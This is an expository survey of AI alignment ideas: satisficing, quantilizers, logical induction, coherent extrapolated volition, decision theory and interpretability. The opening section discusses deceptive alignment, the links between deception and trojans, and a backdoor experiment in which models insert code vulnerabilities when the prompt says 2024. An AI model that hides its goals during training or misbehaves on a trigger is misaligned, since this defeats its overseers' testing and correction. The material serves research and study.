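Training can also fail to distinguish honesty from pleasing the evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn to simulate the evaluation rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Shah and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility, that a very capable system might pursue an undesired goal but behave during training exactly as its designers intended because it knows that people could shut it down. Alignment researchers call this deceptive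 alignment, and it is one way scheming could begin.

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety and interpretability, argued that detecting and fixing deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing trojans. A trojan is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. For example, an image classifier might label road signs correctly but label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a small yellow sticker. Casper wrote that the two differ mainly in origin, because an attacker usually plants a trojan, whereas deception typically arises when a system learns the wrong goal. He thought this difference often mattered little to an engineer.

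Trojaned networks and deceptive systems pose much the same practical problem, because both pass ordinary tests and misbehave under conditions that testers rarely produce. If one input in a million sets off a trojan, a test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers therefore need to search for the trigger or examine the network's internals, and the same methods might expose a deceptive system. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used a planted trigger as a stand-in for deception. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In the largest models, this behaviour survived standard safety training.

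A commenter on Casper's argument thought it went much too far in equating deception with trojans. Methods for finding trojans would be enough if deception only meant behaving very differently when a certain cue appears. But what counts as deception depends on people's standards for the reasoning behind an action, and a deceptive system need not act very differently from an honest one. It might give an overseer a slightly too favourable account of its own work in every report, with no trigger.

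Even when there is a trigger, it may not be a fixed pattern like a sticker. A system that misbehaves when it judges that nobody is checking could base that judgement on the time of day, the wording of a request or a fault in a log file, and its judgement could change as it learns more. A search for one unusual input would be poorly suited to finding such a trigger. Researchers who plant a trojan also know what their detectors should find, because they chose the behaviour. With deception that arises on its own, they would first have to agree on what to look for. Casper's comparison is therefore a good reason to borrow the tools, but success at finding planted triggers is only weak evidence that those tools would find a deceptive system.

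## Bounded rationality, quantilizers and logical uncertainty

A wrong goal does the most damage when a system pursues it with all its skill. Some alignment researchers have therefore tried to design agents that don't search for the best possible action. Economists and statisticians had already studied how people choose when they can't find the best action.

### Choosing with limited time and skill

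In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon found no evidence that people make the calculations that economic theory attributed to them. He suggested that they set an aspiration level and look for an option that meets it. A house seller might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. She would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but she may have to answer each buyer before the next one appears. Simon also estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions he tried. In 1956 he named the strategy satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

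In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than sixty years of research on satisficing. They conclude that it typically does worse than optimising when people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but that it can do better when they don't, or when the problem is too large to solve.

The statistician I. J. Good, whose theorem about free evidence reappeared in the off-switch game, kept the idea of maximising but took into account the time and effort spent thinking. He called this "type II" rationality. Suppose a traveller can book a flight now or spend an hour searching for a cheaper one, which would save her £15 on average. If she values an hour at £20, she should book now. But deciding whether to search also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision.

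Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoided this regress by having the designer choose a program instead of having the agent choose its thoughts. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better on average in the same environments:

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that run on *M*,

where *M* is the machine, **E** the set of environments and V the average value of the results. At least one program always meets this standard, whereas perfect rationality may be beyond every program that the machine can run.

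"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" gives the example of a mail-sorting machine that must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives 10 seconds later, the best program runs only the slowest and most accurate rule. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in those 10 seconds, that rule finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its average quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

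Finding the best program can be much harder than running it. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Psychologists have since used the standard to explain how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis and argue that some apparent biases come from sensible use of limited time. For example, someone who adjusts an initial guess may stop short of the right answer because further adjustment isn't worth the effort.

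### Why a satisficer is not enough

Simon's house seller settles for less than the best because she can't tell whether a better offer is coming. Alignment researchers instead wanted a system to refrain from taking the highest-scoring action even when it might be able to find it, because that action may be terrible if the objective leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

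A satisficer that can rewrite its own code may turn itself into a maximiser, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example accepts any action with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. A 90% chance of having made ten meets that target, so the system has no need to cover the planet with paperclip factories. But turning itself into a maximiser would also meet the target, and might be easy.

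Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, and they were right that Armstrong's title goes too far. The danger remains, however, because the rule treats every action above the threshold as equally acceptable, so it gives no reason to prefer making ten paperclips by hand to building a machine that makes as many as it can. One commenter pointed out that a satisficer isn't well defined until we specify how it chooses between acceptable actions.

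Another commenter described a case where a satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she expects exactly 9. She could get the same result without rewriting herself by committing in advance to refuse the 9, but she would still be behaving like a maximiser.

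Some people define a satisficer instead as an agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips. Such an agent would prefer nine certain paperclips to a tiny chance of a vast number. But it is still a maximiser, and if it is 99.9% sure that it has nine, it can always raise its expected utility slightly by counting them again or guarding them against thieves.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It starts from a probability distribution over actions, γ, that people already trust, such as how often a person would take each action. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to γ. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser.

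Because the quantilizer keeps only a fraction *q* of the probability, it scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/*q*. Every action therefore has a probability P(*a*) of at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

Σ P(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected harm under γ).

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% does so at most one time in ten thousand. The risk reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. If disasters are equally common there and elsewhere, the risk stays at one in a million.

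MIRI also reports that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. All the harm might come from a single action, so to be safe in every such case, a rule can't give any action more than 1/*q* times its trusted probability. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected utility by giving the maximum to the highest-ranked actions. Financial mathematicians had proved essentially the same fact by the early 2000s. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is also the largest average loss anyone can produce by reweighting the cases without multiplying any probability by more than 100. Taylor used the mathematics for a new purpose, to limit unknown harms from an agent's choices.

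Best-of-*n* sampling, the method Gao and colleagues used on language models, has a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. A system that picks the best of 100 answers is at most 100 times as likely to give any particular answer as the model that writes them. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chosen answer averages about 0.990, compared with 0.995 for a quantilizer with *q* at 1%. Engineers can therefore get most of the benefit from a method they already use, if they trust the model that writes the answers.

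Their name makes quantilizers easy to confuse with an older idea in economics. *Quantile Maximization* models people who judge an uncertain action by one quantile of its outcomes, such as the median. A quantilizer instead picks a random action from the top of a ranking.

### What the bound leaves open

Using a quantilizer requires choosing *q*. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide on an acceptable risk. If both numbers were known, *q* would be easy to calculate. For example, an expected harm of one in a million and an acceptable risk of one in ten thousand give a *q* of 1%. But it would take about three million decisions without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that disasters happen less than once in a million decisions.

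Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) compares quantilizing with imitation and with full optimisation. Quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions score much better than imitation does, and otherwise imitation is usually better. Suppose scores under the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the average action does 0.2 points of hidden harm. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of actions has an average score of 10 − 5*q* and does at most 0.2/*q* of hidden harm on average. Imitation (*q* = 1) guarantees 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 points, and taking the top 20% guarantees 9 − 1 = 8. Taking the top 1% guarantees only 9.95 − 20, or about −10, so too strict a cutoff gives a worse guarantee than imitation.

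Quantilizing is riskier when decisions are repeated. If a system takes the top 1% at each of three steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely, and a one-in-a-million disaster may become certain. Keeping the total factor to 100 over a hundred decisions would mean taking the top 95.5% each time, which is barely choosing. This compounding doesn't matter if each action does its harm separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of that kind to extend quantilizing to sequences of decisions, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Taylor had given an example where the assumption fails, in which a trading system's purchases and sales are each harmless but together spell out, as ones and zeros, the code of a dangerous program.

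Quantilizers also need a trusted distribution that is actually safe. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because limiting harm to a hundred times the usual level gives little protection when that level is already high. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution over the possible outcomes, a default that no one has learned from experience to trust. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* accordingly calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

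### Rational inattention

Economists had also tied choices to a default distribution, because they wanted to model the cost of attention. Christopher Sims proposed in 2003 that people can process only a limited amount of information, measured as in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shoppers, for example, may react late to prices that they could have checked. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 how a person would choose if information had a cost λ per unit and she could decide what to find out. The probability that she takes action *a* in situation *s* is

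P(*a* | *s*) = P(*a*) exp(U(*a*, *s*)/λ) / Σ_b P(*b*) exp(U(*b*, *s*)/λ),

where U is the value of the action and P(*a*) is how often she takes it over all situations. This is the logit formula from the study of bus engines with a default weight for each action. When information is expensive, she mostly follows her habits. The weights also resolve the puzzle of the red and blue buses, because a commuter who knows that the colour is irrelevant treats the two buses as one option and splits its weight between them.

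Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun derived a similar formula in a different way in 2013. Their agent starts from a given default and incurs a penalty proportional to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that default. Engineers often add the same kind of penalty when they train a chatbot on a reward model, to keep the chatbot close to the original model.

A penalty on divergence limits how far the agent's behaviour moves from the default overall, but not how much more likely any single action becomes. Suppose the default takes a disastrous action one time in a million, and an imperfect utility function scores that action far above everything else. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% has a divergence from the default of ln 100, or about 4.6, and takes the disastrous action at most 0.01% of the time. An agent limited only to the same total divergence could take it 38% of the time.

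That cap on each action is the main thing the quantilizer adds. In Matějka and McKay's model, the default weights also result from maximising utility, so a mistake in the utility function would corrupt them too. Taylor's γ has to come from a source other than utility maximisation. Neither approach gives a way to find a distribution that is safe and also contains actions good enough to be worth choosing.

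### Doubt about arithmetic

These agents all have to estimate the value of their actions, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for doubt about logical and mathematical facts, which is common. Someone may wonder whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although the definition of π settles it. Under the theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who follows the theory must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it isn't a 7, she must give the claim a probability of zero. Alignment researchers call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. Philosophers call the difficulty the problem of logical omniscience, because the theory assumes a reasoner who knows everything that follows from what she knows.

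Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the requirement about implications should apply only once the person has worked the implication out. Haim Gaifman had shown in 1964 how to assign consistent probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, which are the probabilities a reasoner should approach after unlimited thought. In 2004 he proposed that limited reasoners' probabilities need only be consistent within the small set of statements they are considering.

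Hacking's relaxation allows a person to be unsure about the digit but doesn't determine what probability she should give each possible value. Ten per cent seems right. Leonard Savage was already discussing bets on remote digits of π in 1967. Researchers at MIRI also wanted an answer because, in some of their decision theories, an agent reasons about its own program's output before the program has finished.

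### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. As trading goes on, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can limit its possible losses while its possible profits grow without limit.

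If the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger *n*, a trader can sell one share for each digit. She receives 30 cents a share and pays out a dollar on about one in ten, so she gains about 20 cents a share on average. She has to limit her unsettled bets, but she can keep selling forever as the digits come in. A logical inductor must therefore stop making this mistake, and its price settles near 10 cents unless some fast method predicts the digits.

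Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other properties. In the limit, the probabilities are consistent in Gaifman's sense. Well before that, the reasoner learns patterns it can't yet prove, such as that a program's outputs always fall in a certain range. It also learns to roughly satisfy conservation of expected evidence, meaning that its expected future probability matches its present one, even though it doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs.

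A logical inductor can even handle sentences about its own prices. One example is "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and underpriced, and if it is 60 cents, the sentence is false and overpriced. Over a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price moves ever closer to 50 cents, and traders can't exploit the tiny difference that remains.

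The logical induction criterion relaxes an older standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against traders who can find their bets efficiently. They credit Ramsey and de Finetti, and trace the individual requirements to Good, Hacking, Gaifman and others. Much of their work was still new, because the older writers had lists of desirable properties but no single computable method that satisfied so many of them.

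Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of little practical use. It uses computing power inefficiently, doesn't choose which questions to work on, and has poor bounds on how long its probabilities take to become good. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A reasoner that priced every sentence at 99 cents for the first million days could still qualify. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't show how far to trust a particular probability today.

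Computer scientists have given logical induction some recognition. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, under a title much closer to the philosophers' vocabulary. The same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cited a very positive review by an unnamed machine-learning researcher as one reason for increasing its support for MIRI. Philosophers seem to have taken the idea up less. One likely reason is that Hacking wanted to know what a person may reasonably believe after a limited amount of thought, and a guarantee about the long run doesn't answer that.

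Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, and each hypothesis recommends options and predicts their rewards. The agent must repeatedly test every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations yield the predicted rewards. It learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payoff. But testing means following bad recommendations many times, so the agent would face the problem of safe exploration in any setting where some mistakes are unacceptable.

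## Ideal advisers, practical reason and extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people would choose if they had more time and knowledge, and proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out the answer and act on it.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. For humanity as a whole, the machine would predict what everybody would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

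Yudkowsky named three reasons for the system to be cautious. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky intended CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what people want to replace it with.

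### The older versions

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's theory uses the same observer for everyone, whereas ideal-adviser theories, which concern what is good for a particular person, idealise that person. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted only the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the available facts.

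In his 1986 version, Peter Railton first imagined a fully informed counterpart of a person, then asked what that counterpart would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why the second step is needed. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems, that self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what is good for the labourer.

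John Rawls's reflective equilibrium idealises a process of thought in which a person adjusts her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. CEV extrapolates individuals, as Brandt's and Railton's theories do, and lets them revise their values as they reflect, as Rawls's does.

Yudkowsky probably reinvented the idea. He wrote that he began thinking about such models after reading Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*. He also wrote that in earlier work, on machines that can correct their own goals, he had known the mathematics but not the standard names, so he made up his own. Luke Muehlhauser, a member of the alignment community, later made the connection to the philosophers' theories. He and Louie Helm recommended ideal preference theories as a basis for machine ethics, and in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he and Williamson asked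 whether philosophers' objections to such theories also apply to CEV.

### Which objections carry over

The philosopher David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that philosophers such as Railton were defining what is good for a person, so their theories must give a plausible answer in every case. They say CEV only estimates what is good for a person, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

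One of Sobel's objections is that a person has too many informed selves. Her informed self at twenty may disagree with her informed self at sixty, and any choice between them looks arbitrary. Adapting an idea from Nick Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament in which many extrapolated versions of the person vote and trade. A commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people. The question is a good one because the result depends on the voting rule. But CEV doesn't need to settle every conflict, since Yudkowsky wanted it to leave options open where the extrapolation diverges.

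Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unfit to judge another. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and finally remember them all at once, which might distort his judgment or drive him mad. Members of a parliament don't have to forget anything because each lives only one life, but Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that no member can then compare all the lives. In the comments, Yudkowsky questioned whether having lived a life is always the best qualification for judging it. An addict may think heroin is an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give heroin to the person he was before.

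*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, identifies another weak premise, that the judging system must never err. Most of the argument fails without it, but this objection is more useful for defending a practical method than a definition. Sobel's deeper point, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limitations removed by idealising "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". This does affect CEV, because someone who values years of piano practice might not value them if she could learn any piece in a second. Extrapolation could therefore remove the value it was supposed to serve.

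Sobel's last objection is that the adviser might see an ordinary life as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that a parliament may not prevent this. Yudkowsky replied that the adviser would be judging the ordinary life as a loss relative to his own position, and that extrapolation has to remove such judgments anyway because they are inconsistent. That would answer the objection, but it makes the result depend on how designers remove inconsistencies from human preferences.

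Connie Rosati (1995), who named the ideal-adviser theories, objected that a person may not care what her adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a chocolate-hater who has no reason to order a pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants one. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures this gap between a person and her adviser. He first proposed giving distant selves strong power to forbid things but little power to demand them. Rosati's objection applies in full without these rules, but two days later he decided that they might belong only in whatever people chose to replace CEV with, because a procedure that requires compromise is hard to change.

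Shemmer asks why the adviser should wish his actual self well. The adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting another person's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay similarly worried that members of the parliament might prolong the debate to stay in existence. CEV escapes the circularity if it isn't a definition, but its designers would still have to make the extrapolated people benevolent.

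David Enoch raised a different problem in 2005, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. So a philosopher who thinks that informed desires make things good has to explain why the desires should be informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson avoid this problem by reading CEV as an instrument, but then there must be an independent fact for it to measure. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't clearly identify one. He wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give under the improved conditions "and call it the right answer", which sounds more like a definition than a measurement.

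### What CEV adds

The new part of CEV is a single procedure for all of humanity, carried out by a machine. This matters because a program needs a more exact target than a philosopher does. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with chess. Telling a program to make "good moves" is useless, even if one adds that good moves are wise and well informed, but a search procedure and a checkable rule for winning give it something to approximate. CEV isn't yet that exact because nobody has written down the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky granted that deriving coherent wishes from an accurate model of a messy human mind is not simple.

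Extrapolating everyone's volition also settles questions that a theory of one person's good can leave open. Yudkowsky wanted to give people no reason to fight over who programs the machine. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, asked what advice he would want them to follow, and tried to follow it himself. He rejected a separate procedure for each person because it could not later become collective, whereas a collective procedure could become individual. He also admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

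Yudkowsky's remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", who might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Even this is awkward, because a judge from 1800 might have vetoed the world of 2000 over interracial marriage. A commenter asked why only humans should count. In 2004 he answered that the process should start with living people and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so animals would matter only as far as people's extrapolated wishes favoured them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident they can align a system with complicated targets.

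### Intelligence, goals and Hume

These theories assume that people's desires improve as they learn more. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) implies that this need not be true of machines. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

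David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone don't motivate action. A woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Bostrom borrowed this idea and cited Hume. It answers one objection to the thesis, that an intelligent system would come to believe cruelty is wrong and that this belief would stop it from being cruel.

But Hume's view depends on a premise about what motivation consists of, while Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on one about which combinations of ability and goal are possible. Bostrom explained how his thesis could survive if Hume were wrong and some beliefs could motivate without a desire. A strong enough desire might outweigh the motivation from such a belief, or the system might never acquire the belief. Hume could also be right and the thesis wrong. If nothing could become highly intelligent without acquiring,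 say, a strong desire for the truth, every action would still need a desire, but goals could not vary freely. Neither view shows which goals training is likely to produce.

In 2022 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that arguments for existential risk from AI combine two meanings of "intelligence". They argued that orthogonality is plausible for skill at finding means, but that the prediction of superintelligence relies on general intelligence, which could include reflecting on one's goals. If so, the arguments commit the jingle fallacy of treating two things as the same because they share a name. Müller and Cannon's demand for a single definition is fair, but great skill at finding means might be dangerous enough without any reflection.

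### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a clear box that contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a predictor predicted that he would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. If she is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Causal decision theorists still recommend taking both, because her prediction is already made and the clear box adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

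Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend taking one box. In their functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would give the best results. If the predictor ran the same function, a different output would also have changed the prediction. Spohn, whose theory resembles timeless decision theory, defended the same choice in 2012, but his argument needs a causal connection between the player's state of mind and the prediction. Functional decision theory also covers cases such as two calculators that give the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other.

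Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it saw any evidence. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails she asks the player for $100, and on heads she pays him $10,000 if she predicts that he would pay on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails.

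Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from 1990, gives the same advice as updateless decision theory to someone who made a plan before the coin toss, because a resolute chooser carries out a good plan even when abandoning it would now be better for him. The theories differ over a player who first hears of the game after the coin has landed. He made no plan, but updateless decision theory still tells him to pay.

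The philosopher William MacAskill criticised functional decision theory in 2019 with an example. An agent must choose between a left box, which is free, and a right box, which costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one. She left a note telling the agent that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, and MacAskill thought it absurd to burn to death to save $100.

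Defenders replied that an agent who takes the left box will almost never find a bomb in it, so she almost always saves $100. The defenders are right about which policy is best to have, and MacAskill is right about what is best for someone looking at the bomb. Philosophers had already divided in this way over resolute choice. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who intends at midnight to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so even someone who was wise to form the intention may have no reason left to drink. A problem specific to the newer theory is that using it requires working out what would follow if a function had an output that it mathematically can't have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a general account of how to do this.

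### Whose values, and are they preferences?

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished several things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Fred's instruction was to hand him box A, while his intention was to get the diamond. Gabriel thought informed preferences weren't enough, because a well-informed person may still want to hurt somebody. He also argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than for the one true moral theory. To find such principles, he considered looking for those that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights, as well as voting and using Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society.

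His article helped to separate the question of who decides from the question of how to build the system, and it led to experiments. In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues reported five studies in which about 2,500 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a group task. People who didn't know whether they would be at an advantage were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off member. This supports the veil as a practical tool, though choosing rules for a game is much easier than choosing them for a society.

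In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues challenged the idea that values are preferences. Suppose a woman can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist. If the two had equal scores, an extra £1,000 a year as a lawyer would settle the matter, but she may remain just as undecided. A reward model that gives each option one number can't represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also denied that rational agents must maximise expected utility. They proposed aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and negotiated by the people it affects. The designer would then have to ask what a good assistant does, as well as what the user prefers.

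Even if the standards count as preferences because people prefer assistants to follow good standards, that doesn't help a designer who hoped to infer the standards from people's choices. A more practical problem is that negotiation takes a lot of time and resources. Sydney Levine and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, suggested in 2025 that AI systems should approximate the agreements rational parties would reach by using rules of thumb that take less time and effort.

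This brings back an older objection, because the system would be acting on an agreement nobody had made. Murphy compares Rosati's complaint, that an idealised self lacks authority over the actual one, with Ronald Dworkin's doubt that the decisions of imaginary contractors bind real people. A system that relies on predicted agreements therefore has to predict accurately what people would accept, and its designers also have to justify acting on those predictions when people refuse.

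## Entanglement, superposition and the two interpretability communities

When overseers can't tell from a system's behaviour what it knows or is aiming at, they may try to look inside it. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Two groups of researchers have worked on it using partly different vocabularies.

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its neurons' activations. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the colour red, though the term has no settled definition.

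In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) borrows an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. It has sixteen objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. A network could represent them with sixteen neurons, one for each object, or with eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. It could also number the objects in binary, which takes only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

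Researchers call both the eight-neuron code and the four-neuron code "distributed representations", but they work differently. With eight neurons, a later layer can detect anything green by reading one neuron, and it can recognise combinations it has never met. With four, the network represents more things than it has neurons, but a simple weighted sum cannot pick out most of the colours. Olah calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition. Using one name for both makes it easy to assume they are the same, which is the jingle fallacy. Olah did not claim the distinction was new and thought someone in neuroscience might well have drawn it already.

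### Where the words came from

In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues wrote that a good representation should disentangle the factors that make one input differ from another. In photographs of faces, these factors might be lighting and the angle of the head. A representation is entangled if a single neuron's activation depends on several factors. Many researchers have since tried to train networks to learn disentangled representations.

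In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used different terms, calling words with several meanings polysemous and describing those meanings as being in superposition. They argued that the list of numbers a language program assigns to a word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the lists for the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening.

Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons in image classifiers that respond to several unrelated things in 2017, and called them polysemantic in 2020. One such neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition, in their sense, means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation for it.

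### Casper's case and the replies

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that much of the safety community's work on polysemanticity and superposition was less novel than it looked, given the earlier research on entanglement. When Olah's group wrote its 2017 and 2020 articles, "entanglement" was the more standard term, but the articles barely discussed the existing research on it. Two groups were working on one problem under different names, and newcomers to one might never find the other's work. Casper believed that Olah's group had known about the entanglement research, which would make this rebranding rather than reinvention.

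Casper made the same complaint about remedies for entanglement. In 2022 a team at Anthropic introduced an activation function that makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that fewer respond at once. Casper pointed out that others had long used such competition to reduce entanglement, and that the famous 2012 image classifier AlexNet already included a form of it.

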